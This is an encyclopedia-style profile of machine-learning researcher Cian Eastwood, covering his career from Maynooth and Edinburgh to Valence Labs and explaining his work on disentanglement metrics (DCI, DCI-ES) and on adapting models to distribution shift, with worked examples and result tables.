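# Cian Eastwood's career and research

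## Education, supervisors and posts

Cian Eastwood is a machine-learning researcher who studies how to build models that keep working when conditions change. He describes his interests on his website as "preparing models for new scenarios/contexts". He studied computer science in Ireland and artificial intelligence in Scotland, then took a PhD at the University of Edinburgh jointly with the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, Germany. He then joined Valence Labs, the AI research group of the American drug-discovery company Recursion. All ten papers he lists on his website have co-authors. He is the first-named author on eight, and shares first authorship on six of those with one or two colleagues.

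### Maynooth and Edinburgh

Eastwood studied for a BSc in computer science at Maynooth, west of Dublin, from 2012 to 2016 and graduated top of his class. He spent the autumn of 2014 on exchange at the University of Toronto and half of 2015 as an intern at the consultancy Accenture. In 2016 he moved to Edinburgh for a one-year MSc in artificial intelligence. His thesis, on information-maximising generative adversarial networks, won the prize for the best in the programme. These are image generators trained to make some of their inputs control recognisable properties of the picture, such as the slant of a handwritten digit. He returned to the question of which input controls which property in much of his later work.

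From November 2017 he was a research assistant to Taku Komura at Edinburgh, working on generative models of human movement. By then he had begun to publish with Chris Williams, the Edinburgh professor who became his PhD supervisor. Their first joint paper, on the DCI framework for scoring representations, appeared at a workshop at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, in 2017 and at the ICLR conference in 2018, before he began his PhD.

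### A PhD in two places

Eastwood started his PhD in September 2018. His CV of 8 February 2024 lists two supervisors, Williams and Bernhard Schölkopf, who heads the Empirical Inference department in Tübingen. Edinburgh's archive instead lists Williams and Matthias Hennig as advisors for his thesis, *Shift happens* (2024). The archive probably omits Schölkopf because it records only the university's own staff, though this is a guess. Hennig did not co-author any paper on the CV.

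The joint arrangement seems to have been a long exchange rather than a double degree. ELLIS, a European network of machine-learning institutes, runs a doctoral programme in which students spend part of their time at a second institution. *Invariance and Causality in Machine Learning*, Eastwood's project page for that programme, dates his exchange from 1 April 2021 to 28 September 2022, almost eighteen months. He wrote one thesis, which the University of Edinburgh published. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems lists him among its department's PhD alumni but names only Williams as his supervisor.

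Williams is a co-author of four of the ten papers on Eastwood's website and Schölkopf of five, including one they share, a 2022 paper on changes of measuring device. The Williams papers run from 2018 to 2022 and the Schölkopf papers from 2022 to 2023, so the focus of Eastwood's work moved to Tübingen around the time of the exchange and stayed there for a while. The call for papers for a NeurIPS 2023 workshop still listed him under both institutions a year after the exchange had ended.

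There are three different dates for the end of the PhD:

| Source of the date | End of the PhD |
|---|---|
| ELLIS project page | 30 September 2022 |
| CV of 8 February 2024 | January 2024 |
| Edinburgh archive | thesis issued 18 March 2024 |

Eastwood cannot have finished in September 2022, the first date, because the thesis includes papers from ICLR 2023 and NeurIPS 2023, and Eastwood was still working at Google DeepMind as a PhD student in December 2023. September 2022 looks like the planned end of a four-year doctorate that ran over. The other two dates are easy to reconcile, since a university library often issues a thesis some weeks after the student finishes it.

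### What he set out to study

Standard machine learning methods assume that a model will be used on the same kind of data it was trained on. Statisticians call such data independent and identically distributed. In practice, this assumption often fails. For example, a model trained on one hospital's X-rays can perform worse at a second hospital with a different scanner. Researchers call the difference between the training data and the data in use a distribution shift, and each set of conditions under which data are collected, such as one hospital or one scanner, a domain.

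In his ELLIS project statement, Eastwood proposed to address the problem through causality. His approach was to look for relationships that stay the same in data from several domains, and to treat these invariances as clues to the causal mechanisms that produced the data. For example, if a certain shadow on the lung goes with pneumonia in every hospital, but a metal marker in the corner of the image goes with it in only one, the shadow probably has to do with the disease and the marker probably has to do with how that hospital handles its patients. His central hypothesis was that these invariances reveal how a system can change, and so how to prepare a model for changes that have not happened yet.

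It is a hypothesis with an obvious weakness, since a relationship can hold in every hospital sampled so far and then break in the next one. His later papers on shift address how far to trust an invariance.

The statement sets out two lines of work. The first is training predictors that rely on the invariant relationships, and the second is causal representation learning. A representation is the list of numbers into which a model turns an input such as an image. In most models, the individual numbers don't have to mean anything. Causal representation learning tries to recover the variables a person would use to describe the input, and how those variables affect one another. In a photograph of a red ball on a table, they would include the ball's colour and position. The approach appeals to researchers worried about shift because a change in the world often affects only a few such variables.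 Moving a lamp, for example, changes the lighting and nearly every pixel, but not the ball's colour or position.

### Placements at Meta, Spotify and Google DeepMind

Eastwood spent most of the last part of the PhD on industry internships. May 2023 is the only month between August 2022 and December 2023 without an internship on Eastwood's CV.

He spent nine of those months at FAIR, Meta's fundamental research lab, in New York and London. He worked there on self-supervised learning, in which a model learns from unlabelled data by solving tasks built from the data itself. This led to a paper on disentangled representations, with Mark Ibrahim, Diane Bouchacourt and Pascal Vincent among the co-authors. He spent the summer of 2023 at Spotify's Causal Inference Lab, working on representations of complicated "treatments", the term in causal inference for interventions whose effects on people are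 being measured. Unlike a drug dose, which is a single number, a playlist is a long list of songs that an analyst has to compress before measuring its effect on a listener. His CV lists no paper from Spotify.

From September to December 2023 he worked at Google DeepMind on an image generator, which has little to do with distribution shift. A transformer, the network design behind chatbots, normally produces its output by choosing one token after another from a fixed vocabulary. Earlier systems made pictures this way by first converting each image into codes from a finite codebook, which loses detail if the codebook is small and leaves much of it unused if it is large. *GIVT* (Tschannen, Eastwood and Mentzer, 2023) removed the codebook. By default, a first network compresses an image of 256 by 256 pixels into a sequence of 256 vectors, each made of 16 real numbers. The transformer takes in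 those vectors through a linear layer instead of a lookup table. For the next vector it outputs a probability distribution, a mixture of 16 Gaussians, whose means, variances and weights come to 528 numbers. The system draws a vector from that mixture, feeds it back in and repeats until the sequence is complete, and a decoder then turns the sequence into a picture. On the ImageNet photo collection, a version with 0.3 billion parameters scored 3.35 on FID, which measures the statistical distance between generated and real images (lower is better). VQGAN, a codebook model with 1.4 billion parameters, scored 5.20. At 512 pixels a larger GIVT scored 2.92 against 3.04 for the best diffusion model in the comparison, but it had more parameters, and the diffusion model did better at 256 pixels. *GIVT* trained the compressing network and the transformer separately and left joint training for future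 work.

### Talks and workshops

Eastwood gave four invited talks in November and December 2022. Three were by video link, to groups at Saarland University, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Copenhagen, and the fourth was in person at New York University, during his first stint at Meta. In the abstract for the New York talk, *Shift happens* (Eastwood, 2022), he used the title he later gave his thesis and grouped his work under domain adaptation, domain generalisation and causal or disentangled representation learning.

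A year later, Eastwood and seven others, including Schölkopf, organised NeurIPS's *Causal Representation Learning* workshop, held on 15 December 2023. Gemma Moran of Rutgers University gave an invited talk and Jason Hartford had a poster. Within about a year, both had co-authored a paper with Eastwood from Valence Labs. In 2023 Eastwood also sat on the organising committee of CLeaR, a conference on causal learning and reasoning.

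Neither Eastwood's website nor his CV contains any statement on AI safety or AI policy. The "safety-critical settings" in his thesis abstract are hospitals and self-driving cars, where a model that fails when conditions change can hurt someone.

### The move to Valence Labs

Eastwood joined Valence Labs between February and December 2024. His CV of 8 February 2024 lists no post after DeepMind, but the first version of *Towards Scientific Discovery with Dictionary Learning* (Donhauser, Ulicna and colleagues, December 2024) gives his affiliation as Valence Labs. He is the sixth of seven authors on the preprint, which is about finding biological concepts inside a model of cell images.

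His website listed him as a Senior Research Scientist in May 2026, and no later change of post has been found. The title may be out of date, since the site's list of papers stops in 2024 and includes none of his work from Valence.

Hartford, who leads a research unit at Valence Labs and holds a fellowship at the University of Manchester, describes most of his research as causal representation learning, causal inference and the design of experiments. Eastwood came from another group with those interests. The main change was in his data, which went from photographs and hospital scans to cells.

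The table lists all the stages of his education and career. Most of the periods come from his CV. The collaborators listed for each period are his supervisors and the co-authors of his papers from that time.

| Period | Place | Role | Main collaborators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2016 | Maynooth (Toronto in autumn 2014) | BSc | – |
| 2016–2017 | Edinburgh | MSc | – |
| Nov 2017 – Sept 2018 | Edinburgh | Research assistant | Komura; Williams |
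| Sept 2018 – Jan 2024 | Edinburgh | PhD | Williams, Mason, Li, Fisher |
| Apr 2021 – Sept 2022 | Max Planck, Tübingen | Exchange during the PhD | Schölkopf, von Kügelgen, Nicolicioiu, Singh |
| Aug 2022 – Apr 2023 | Meta, New York and London | Intern | Ibrahim, Bouchacourt, Vincent |
| June – Aug 2023 | Spotify, London | Intern | – |
| Sept – Dec 2023 | Google DeepMind, London | Student researcher | Tschannen, Mentzer |
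| 2024 onwards | Valence Labs | Research scientist | Hartford, Donhauser, Ulicna |

### Valence Labs within Recursion

Recursion created Valence Labs in 2023. According to Utah Business' *Recursion launches Valence Labs*, the company formed it from its own machine-learning research teams and the staff of Valence Discovery, a firm it had recently bought. In a spring 2026 job advertisement, *Machine Learning Research Scientist*, the lab describes itself as Recursion's "frontier AI research engine", with teams in London and Montreal and close ties to Mila, the Montreal deep-learning institute.

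Its main goal is what Valence Labs calls a virtual cell: a computer model that predicts how a cell will respond to a perturbation, meaning a deliberate change such as switching off a gene or adding a drug, and that also explains the response in terms of the molecules involved. If such a model worked well enough, chemists could try out many treatments on a computer and keep the laboratory for checking the best ones. The lab concedes that virtual cells are still an ambition, because the molecular interactions inside a cell are so many and so tangled. What it does have is an unusual amount of data to work with. It puts Recursion's store at more than 60 petabytes, much of it from automated experiments in which robots perturb cells and record what happens. (Recursion's chief executive, Najat Khan, gave the figure as more than 50 in August 2026.)

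Valence Labs publishes papers and also builds tools for Recursion's own drug programmes, and it judges its progress partly by their effect on those programmes. So Eastwood's published papers since 2024 may be only part of his work.

In its results for the second quarter of 2026, Recursion (2026) reported five programmes in clinical trials, partnerships with Sanofi and with Roche and its subsidiary Genentech, and more than $500 million received from partners so far. Genentech had just started early drug discovery on a neuroscience target that the two companies found with models comparing the effects of more than 17,000 genes on cells. This is close to the work Valence Labs does. Recursion was also cutting costs, with planned cash operating expenses of $375 million for 2026, nearly 40% below the comparable figure for 2024, and expected its cash to last until early 2028.

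On the same occasion, Khan announced that Hoifung Poon, who had spent more than 15 years at Microsoft Research, was joining as Chief AI Officer. Poon's role was to bring the company's frontier research and applied AI under one strategy. Earlier in the year, Khan had listed Valence Labs among the acquisitions that gave Recursion its foundation in chemistry and AI, but she did not mention the lab this time. It is unclear how much independence it will keep under Poon.

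## Measuring and learning disentangled representations

A factor of variation is an underlying property that differs between inputs, such as a ball's colour or position. In a disentangled representation, separate numbers stand for separate factors, so repainting the ball changes only one number. Such a representation is easier for people to read, and a later model whose task depends only on position can ignore the colour. When Eastwood began publishing, researchers mostly judged disentanglement by eye, varying one number and checking whether the generated picture changed in only one way. His first paper replaced this visual check with a score.

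### The DCI framework

Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, proposed three scores: disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. Their initials give the framework its name. It needs a dataset with a known value for every factor, which in practice means images that a graphics program rendered from chosen settings. There are four steps:

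1. Train the model on the images.
2. Run each image through the model and record the L numbers of its representation.
3. For each of the K factors, train a predictor that estimates the factor from those numbers.
4. Measure the predictors' errors, and read off how much each number contributed to each estimate.

The contributions form a table R with one row per number and one column per factor, where the entry Rᵢⱼ is the importance of number i for predicting factor j. Eastwood and Williams used two kinds of predictor. For the lasso, a linear regression that pushes unhelpful weights to zero, importance is the absolute size of the number's weight. For the random forest, an average of many decision trees, it is the share of the trees' splits that use the number.

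Disentanglement depends on the rows. Divide each row by its sum, so that its entries become shares Pᵢⱼ that add up to 1. Then

Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log Pᵢⱼ

with logarithms to base K. The sum is the negative of the entropy of the shares, a measure of how evenly they spread. A number that matters for only one factor has an entropy of 0 and scores 1. A number that matters equally for all the factors has an entropy of 1 and scores 0. The overall score D is an average of the Dᵢ, weighted by each row's share of the total importance, so numbers that predict nothing hardly count.

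Completeness is the same calculation on the columns. With Qᵢⱼ for the shares within column j, and logarithms to base L,

Cⱼ = 1 + Σᵢ Qᵢⱼ log Qᵢⱼ

and C is the plain average over the factors. If two numbers both stored the ball's position and nothing else, each would have perfect disentanglement, but the completeness for position would be low. Informativeness, in the 2018 version, is simply the prediction error, so lower is better.

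Suppose a representation has two numbers and there are two factors, colour and position, with importance rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8). The entropy of the first row is 0.47, so D₁ is only about 0.53, even though nine-tenths of the first number's importance is on colour. The entropy of the second row is 0.72, so D₂ is about 0.28. Both rows sum to 1, so they have equal weight and D is about 0.40. The colour column (0.9, 0.2) sums to 1.1, which gives shares of 0.82 and 0.18 and a completeness of about 0.32. The position column (0.1, 0.8) gives shares of 0.11 and 0.89 and a completeness of about 0.50. C is therefore about 0.41.

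### The teapot experiments

Eastwood and Williams tried the framework on 200,000 rendered images of a teapot. The five factors were the camera's azimuth (its angle around the pot), its elevation, and the amounts of red, green and blue. They compared four models, each of which represented an image with ten numbers. Principal component analysis (PCA) is a classical linear method. A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a neural network that learns to compress an image into a few numbers and rebuild it, and a β-VAE is a version that compresses more strongly. InfoGAN is the kind of image generator Eastwood had studied for his MSc.

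| Model | D (lasso) | C (lasso) | Error (lasso) | D (forest) | C (forest) | Error (forest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| VAE | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| β-VAE | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| InfoGAN | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.23 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.13 |

InfoGAN had the best disentanglement and completeness with both predictors, and PCA was worst on everything. For informativeness, InfoGAN had the lowest error with the lasso, but the VAE had the lowest with the random forest, because the VAE stored much of its information in a form that a linear predictor could not extract. Eastwood and Williams pointed out that informativeness depends on the predictor, and the table shows that the other scores do too. PCA's disentanglement is 0.29 with one predictor and 0.50 with the other, although the representation is the same.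 A DCI score therefore means little unless the predictor is named.

Azimuth posed a different problem because it is circular, so a single number cannot represent it without a jump. InfoGAN spread it over three numbers, two of which resembled a sine and a cosine. This is a sensible way to store an angle, but InfoGAN's completeness score for azimuth was only 0.59 with the random forest, compared with at least 0.91 for each of the other factors.

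They had also kept reddish teapots seen from above out of the training data, to test the predictors on an unfamiliar combination of familiar factors. With the random forest, the VAE's error rose from 0.09 to 0.15 and InfoGAN's from 0.13 to 0.31. Handling new combinations is one of the main reasons for wanting disentanglement, yet InfoGAN, which had the highest score, did worse than the VAE. This is only one test on one dataset, but it is an early sign that a high score does not guarantee the expected benefit.

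### What unlabelled images cannot settle

As Eastwood and Williams acknowledged, the framework works only where the true factors are known. This limitation matters because a method that does well on labelled images of teapots may not disentangle unlabelled photographs. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, including Schölkopf, proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) that no method is guaranteed to do so.

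Suppose that images depend on two independent factors, each with the same bell-curve distribution. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives two new variables, each a mixture of the old ones, with the same joint distribution. A model built on the mixtures can produce the same images equally often, so no one can tell from unlabelled images, however many there are, which pair is the true one. The theorem shows that for any set of two or more independent factors with a probability density, there are infinitely many such transformations in which every new variable depends on every old one. The factors therefore lack identifiability, a guarantee that a method can recover the true factors from data, up to stated ambiguities such as their order.

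The theorem does not rule out methods that use extra information or built-in assumptions that suit the data. To test how well existing assumptions worked, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets with 50 random seeds each. The seed and the settings affected the results more than the method did, and the researchers found no way to identify the good models without labels. They also could not confirm that disentangled representations let later models learn from fewer examples.

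DCI's disentanglement score was one of the six metrics in the study. Most of the metrics agreed at least mildly. In *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), Locatello, Bauer and colleagues extended the study to more than 14,000 models and examined the disagreements more closely. Some came from different definitions of disentanglement, and some from how each metric estimates the relationship between factors and numbers, which DCI does with a predictor.

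### Explicitness and the link to identifiability

Eastwood returned to both problems, the predictor and identifiability, in *DCI-ES* (2022), written with colleagues in Tübingen. He shared first authorship with Andrei Nicolicioiu and Julius von Kügelgen, and later included the paper in his thesis as a way to prepare for a change of task. *DCI-ES* starts from a case that the original scores handle badly. When a representation mixes the true factors linearly, so that every number holds an equal part of every factor, disentanglement is 0, the worst possible score, even though a simple linear predictor recovers every factor perfectly.

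Their new score, explicitness (E), measures how complex a predictor the representation needs. They train a series of predictors of growing capacity, for example wider networks or deeper trees, and plot the test loss against the capacity. Then

E = 1 − A / T

where A is the area between this curve and a flat line at the lowest loss reached. T is the area of a triangle: half the range of capacities, times the gap between a baseline loss and the best possible loss. If the simplest predictor already reaches the lowest loss, A is 0 and E is 1. If the loss falls in a straight line from the baseline to the best possible value, E is 0. Informativeness, which they turned round so that 1 is best, depends only on the lowest loss. A slightly noisy copy of the true factors shows the difference, with an explicitness of 0.99 but an informativeness of 0.89.

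They also report size, S = K/L, because larger representations tend to do better on the other two scores. On images with seven factors, an autoencoder that represented each image with five numbers had an informativeness of 0.75 and an explicitness of 0.74. With 500 numbers, the scores were 1.0 and 0.93.

The formal result ties perfect scores to kinds of identifiability:

| Scores equal to 1 | What stays unknown about the factors |
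|---|---|
| D, C, I and E | their order and signs |
| D, C and I | their order, and an invertible rescaling of each |
| I and E | an invertible linear mixing of them |

The proof of the first two rows begins with the importance table. If there are as many numbers as factors and D = C = 1, each row and each column has exactly one non-zero entry, so each factor depends on one number. The rows that involve E also require the weakest predictor to be linear. The importance measure must give zero only to numbers that the predictor doesn't use. SAGE, which Eastwood and colleagues used for neural-network predictors, can violate this condition. It averages each number's contribution to accuracy, so a number that improves accuracy on some images and reduces it on others can score zero even though the predictor uses it. The guarantee therefore doesn't strictly cover the neural-network scores in their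 experiments, as they recognised.

They ran those experiments on Cars3D, a set of rendered cars, and on MPI3D-Real, about a million photographs of a robotic arm holding objects. The table gives the MPI3D-Real scores with a neural-network predictor. The last column gives the disentanglement score with a random forest instead.

| Representation | D | C | I | E | D (forest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
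| Linearly mixed factors | 0.13 | 0.22 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.17 |
| VAE | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| β-VAE | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| Network pre-trained on ImageNet | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.35 |
| Raw pixels | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

The β-VAE is much more disentangled than the VAE but hardly more explicit, which supports the claim that the two scores measure different things. The bottom row is harder to accept, because with a random forest, raw image pixels score twice as high on disentanglement as the β-VAE, which was designed for it. The extended framework makes the choice of predictor more visible but doesn't solve this problem.

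To test whether explicitness is useful, Eastwood and colleagues correlated each score with average performance on 14 artificial tasks across 30 representations. With simple linear predictors, the correlation with performance was 0.96 for explicitness and only 0.15 for disentanglement. With shallow random forests, the correlations were much closer, at 0.88 and 0.80. The 0.96 is less surprising than it looks, because explicitness measures how easily simple predictors recover the true factors, and each task required a simple predictor to compute a weighted sum of those factors or tell whether one exceeded its median. A fairer test would use tasks that people care about, such as recognising objects, which they left to future work.

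### Keeping the style that augmentations discard

Unlabelled images alone can't identify the factors, so a method for learning disentangled representations needs another source of information. The paper from Eastwood's time at Meta, on which he is the first of seven authors, gets this information from data augmentation, the practice of making altered copies of training images.

A common form of self-supervised learning trains a network to give the same representation to two altered copies of a picture, which might differ in crop or colour, and different representations to different pictures. The network learns to discard what the alterations change, which researchers call style, and keep what they leave unchanged, which they call content. This can hurt performance on tasks that depend on the discarded information. For example, ignoring colour can help a model recognise a dog but make it worse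 at telling two species of flower apart.

In *Self-Supervised Disentanglement by Leveraging Structure in Data Augmentations*, Eastwood, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2023) give each kind of alteration its own part of the representation. If the alterations are colour changes and rotations, the representation has three parts: content, colour and rotation. The training data include three kinds of pairs. In the first, the two copies differ in both colour change and rotation, and the content part must be the same for both. In the second, the copies share a colour change but differ in rotation, and the colour part must be the same, so it can encode colour but not rotation. In the third, the copies share a rotation but differ in colour change, and the rotation part must be the same.

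The colour part could meet the matching requirement by storing a second copy of the content. To prevent this, the training objective rewards high entropy, or variety, across all the parts together, and a duplicate adds none. A second entropy term, for the content part alone, ensures that the content is stored there and not spread across the three parts.

They prove that a perfect solution to an idealised version of this objective recovers the content as a block and each style variable separately, in each case up to an invertible transformation. This does not contradict the impossibility theorem, because the network can learn from the pairs which property stayed the same. The proof assumes that the size of the content is known, that each style variable is a single number, and that content and style are statistically independent after the alterations. If colours were changed only slightly,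 bananas would still be mostly yellow, so colour and content would remain related. Eastwood and colleagues call this kind of case "arguably the most realistic setting", and think recovering the style variables in it is probably infeasible.

The first image test used coloured shapes and only the content part. With the usual settings and weak alterations, a linear model could still predict the style from the content part, with an average r² of 0.75 (1 would be perfect). Eastwood and colleagues then raised the weight on matching during training until the two copies agreed almost exactly. The average r² fell to 0.08 while the shape could still be predicted perfectly, so the method can remove style from content. None of the experiments directly checked whether each style part holds its own style variable, which is the theorem's new claim.

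On ImageNet photographs they used two style parts, one for crops and flips and one for changes of colour and blur. They compared the method with SimCLR, a standard self-supervised method, on 13 other tasks:

| | SimCLR | New method, from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the 13 tasks | 47.9 | 50.6 |
| Spatial tasks | 23.8 | 39.1 |
| Texture and colour tasks | 67.8 | 62.8 |
| ImageNet classification | 56.5 | 49.0 |
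| Average of the 13 tasks, one stage earlier | 68.9 | 62.6 |

The gain on spatial tasks is large, but results got worse on tasks that depend on texture and colour, even though one of the two style parts was meant to keep that information. The last row matters most in practice. These networks end in a small extra network, the projector, and the representation just before it works far better on new tasks than the projector's output. For that earlier representation, training from scratch with the new method made results worse, and using it to fine-tune an existing SimCLR model raised the average only from 68.9 to 69.0, so someone who just wants the best representation gains almost nothing. Eastwood and colleagues reported this and said it raised more questions about what the projector does. The paper appeared at two NeurIPS workshops in 2023, and Eastwood's website lists it as a preprint.

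Eastwood has also worked on separating scenes into objects and objects into their properties. A NeurIPS 2020 paper by Li, Eastwood and Fisher combines several two-dimensional views of a scene into a separate representation of each three-dimensional object. Eastwood and Li shared first authorship of *Align-Deform-Subtract*, a 2022 workshop paper with Williams that explains the difference between two images of objects in terms of the objects' properties.

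### DCI in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the 2018 scores, though often only some of them. *Disentanglement in Difference* (2025) focuses on the D score and computes it with linear classifiers. *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* (2026) also reports D, but computes it with gradient-boosted trees, an ensemble in which each tree corrects the errors of the ones before it. The D scores in the two papers are not comparable, because the choice of predictor changed the scores so much on the teapots. *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic* (2025) adapts the framework to sequential data by scoring groups of numbers instead of single ones. *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) compares five metrics, including DCI, on the same models and finds that they give conflicting results about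 which models are disentangled.

The most systematic criticism comes from Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?* They built artificial representations with known properties, so any wrong score had to come from the metric. D was reliable when the factors were independent and there were as many numbers as factors. When the factors were correlated, even modest mixing brought D close to zero. D was too high when there were more numbers than factors. When the numbers were linear mixtures of the factors, D was about 0.42 with one and a half times as many numbers as factors, and about 0.80 with ten times as many. A similar effect may explain the 0.84 for raw pixels, since a photograph has thousands of pixels and only seven factors.

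One strength of D in these tests was that it stayed near 1 when several numbers jointly stored one factor, as InfoGAN's did with the teapot's azimuth. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC), a rival metric that matches each factor to a single number, fell to about 0.65. Even so, Joshi and colleagues found that 25 of 62 conference papers on causal representation learning and a closely related field used MCC, and only two used DCI. *DCI-ES* had proposed its scores to these researchers as a more detailed alternative to MCC, but few seem to have adopted them.

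*From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applied DCI-ES to sparse autoencoders, small networks that re-express a language model's internal representations as a long list of features, most of them zero at any moment. On sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, the features scored high on disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness but low on completeness. Most features responded to one concept, but it generally took about ten of them to capture a concept fully. The separate scores were meant to reveal this kind of difference, which MCC alone could not have shown.

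Mueller and colleagues then turned up the feature most closely tied to each concept and measured what changed in the model's final layer. They expected each feature to change its own concept and little else, because the scores were high. Instead, the average effect on the intended concept was only 0.25 to 0.84 times the combined effect on the others, depending on the model and the type of autoencoder. The scores are based on predicting concepts from features, and a feature that detects a concept well in a sentence may not be the one that controls it in the model's output.

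## Preparing models for changed conditions

In his thesis, Eastwood argues that developers should accept that conditions change and concentrate on preparing for it. How they can prepare depends on how much they know about the change. If they know a hospital may buy a new scanner, for example, they can keep a summary of the old images to compare with the new ones. If they don't know what will change, they can collect data from many domains and see what tends to vary. The thesis presents a method for each of these situations, a third method for using information whose meaning differs between domains, and a fourth work, DCI-ES.

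### Restoring features after a change of device

*Source-Free Adaptation to Measurement Shift via Bottom-Up Feature Restoration* (2021) deals with measurement shift, a change in the measuring system. For example, the same tumour looks different through a new scanner. "Source-free" means adapting the model without the original training data, which is often unavailable in medicine because patient records are private. A new hospital using the model has its own images but no labels for them. Eastwood and Ian Mason were joint first authors, and Williams and Schölkopf were co-authors.

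The method treats a neural network as two parts: an extractor that turns an image into features, and a final layer that turns the features into a diagnosis. If the new scanner has disturbed the features, the remedy is to repair the extractor and leave the final layer alone. Before releasing the model, the developer records a histogram of each feature's values over the training images, and one for each of the final layer's class scores. The histograms take up little space, and the space does not grow with the number of images. At the new hospital, the method computes the same histograms on the unlabelled images and adjusts the extractor until the two sets match. For one feature, the mismatch is

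D = ½ Σ_b (p_b − q_b) log(p_b / q_b)

where p_b is the share of training images in bin b and q_b is the share of new images. If a feature's training shares over three bins are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and a brighter scanner turns them into 0.05, 0.35 and 0.6, the mismatch is about 0.39. It is zero only when the shares are equal. The method minimises the sum over all the features and class scores.

The method first adjusts the layers closest to the image, then frees later ones in stages. The early layers should be able to undo a change such as blur, and changing everything at once can destroy useful structure in later layers. Eastwood also studied more generally which parts of a network to update. *Unit-level surprise in neural networks* (Eastwood, Mason and Williams, 2022), written for a 2021 workshop, proposed using the surprise of individual units to find the few parameters that need to change.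 The three confirmed the idea only in simple settings. Mason's Edinburgh thesis, *Few-shot learning in changing domains*, also covers this work.

The table shows percentage accuracy on the new data. EMNIST-DA is a set of distorted handwritten characters that the team made for these tests. The two CIFAR sets contain corrupted photographs of objects, and Camelyon17 contains tissue images from five hospitals.

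| Test | No adaptation | Best source-free rival | Restoration, all layers at once | Restoration, bottom-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST-DA, average | 29.5 | 80.0 | 74.4 | 86.1 |
| EMNIST-DA, most severe | 3.8 | 55.1 | 15.3 | 84.6 |
| CIFAR-10-C | 57.8 | 86.6 | 87.2 | 89.4 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 36.4 | 67.0 | 65.5 | 68.5 |
| Camelyon17, 50 images per class | 55.8 | 83.7 | 86.0 | 87.0 |
| Camelyon17, all images | 55.8 | 90.6 | 89.5 | 89.7 |

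The bottom-up order made a huge difference on the most severe distortions. Most rival methods make the model more confident in its own guesses, which makes the results worse when the guesses are bad. On those distortions, a model adapted with one such method, pseudo-labelling, was right 2.7% of the time but had almost complete confidence in nearly every answer. On the hospital images, the unadapted model's accuracy fell from 99.3% at its own hospital to 55.8% at the other four, not much better than chance. Restoration recovered most of the loss. Pseudo-labelling did slightly better when all the images were available, but restoration needed fewer images.

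The method works only when the old features are still the right ones. Eastwood and colleagues cite a popular benchmark in which "desk chair" means quite different objects in the two domains, so restoring the old features would not help. Even for a true measurement shift, matching each histogram separately does not guarantee that the features vary together as they did before, unless they are independent. The team suggests disentangled representations as a remedy. The method also needs a similar mix of cases in both places. If the new hospital sees far more cancer, its histograms should differ, and forcing them to match would distort the features. The team also chose their settings using labelled images from the new domain, which a real hospital would rarely have.

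### Minimising a quantile of the error

Feature restoration can begin only once images from the new scanner arrive. Domain generalisation is the harder problem of training a model on several domains so that it works in a new one without any data from it. Researchers usually minimise either the average error across domains or the error in the worst one. A model with a low average error can still fail badly in a few domains. Minimising the worst-case error tends to make a model too conservative, and no one can guarantee performance in every possible domain without assumptions about how domains differ.

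Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, propose something in between. Eastwood and Alexander Robey, of the University of Pennsylvania, are joint first authors of seven. They treat the training domains and future domains as random draws from one population. The user picks a probability α, and training looks for the predictor f that solves

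minimise t, subject to Pr(R_e(f) ≤ t) ≥ α

where R_e(f) is the error of f in a randomly drawn domain e. The smallest such t is the α-quantile of the error, the level that the predictor stays at or below in a fraction α of domains.

In an example with ten equally likely domains, predictor A has an error of 0.10 in nine domains and 0.90 in the tenth, while predictor B has an error of 0.25 in all ten. A has the lower average error (0.18 against 0.25), but B has the lower worst-case error (0.25 against 0.90). With α = 0.8, A's error quantile is 0.10 and B's is 0.25, so the method picks A. With α = 0.95, A's quantile rises to 0.90 because its error is 0.10 in only 90% of domains, so the method picks B. A hospital could choose α by deciding how often it can tolerate a failure.

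There are often only a few training domains, and their errors alone give no information about domains worse than any of them. The algorithm therefore replaces each observed error with a small bell curve and adds the curves up. The result is a smooth distribution that extends beyond the largest error. If the distribution is a single bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, its α-quantile is μ + z_α σ, where z_α is 0 at α = 0.5, about 1.64 at 0.95, and grows without limit as α approaches 1. A very high α therefore penalises any difference in error between domains, until the error is the same everywhere.

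Raising α can make a predictor rely on the causes of an outcome rather than its effects. Suppose that X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂, with Y = X₁ + noise of variance 2 and X₂ = Y + noise whose variance changes from domain to domain. Using X₁ as the guess for Y gives a mean squared error of 2 in every domain. Using X₂ gives an error equal to the variance of X₂'s noise, which in the team's simulation is about 1 in a typical domain but much higher in some. As the team raised α, the trained predictor moved its weight from X₂ to X₁. They prove that in linear models with squared error, the best predictor among those with equal error in every domain is the causal one. The proof requires that the causal predictor's own error doesn't vary between domains, and that the inputs vary enough for the data to separate their influences. The first condition could easily fail in medicine, for example if one hospital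 recorded diagnoses less carefully than another.

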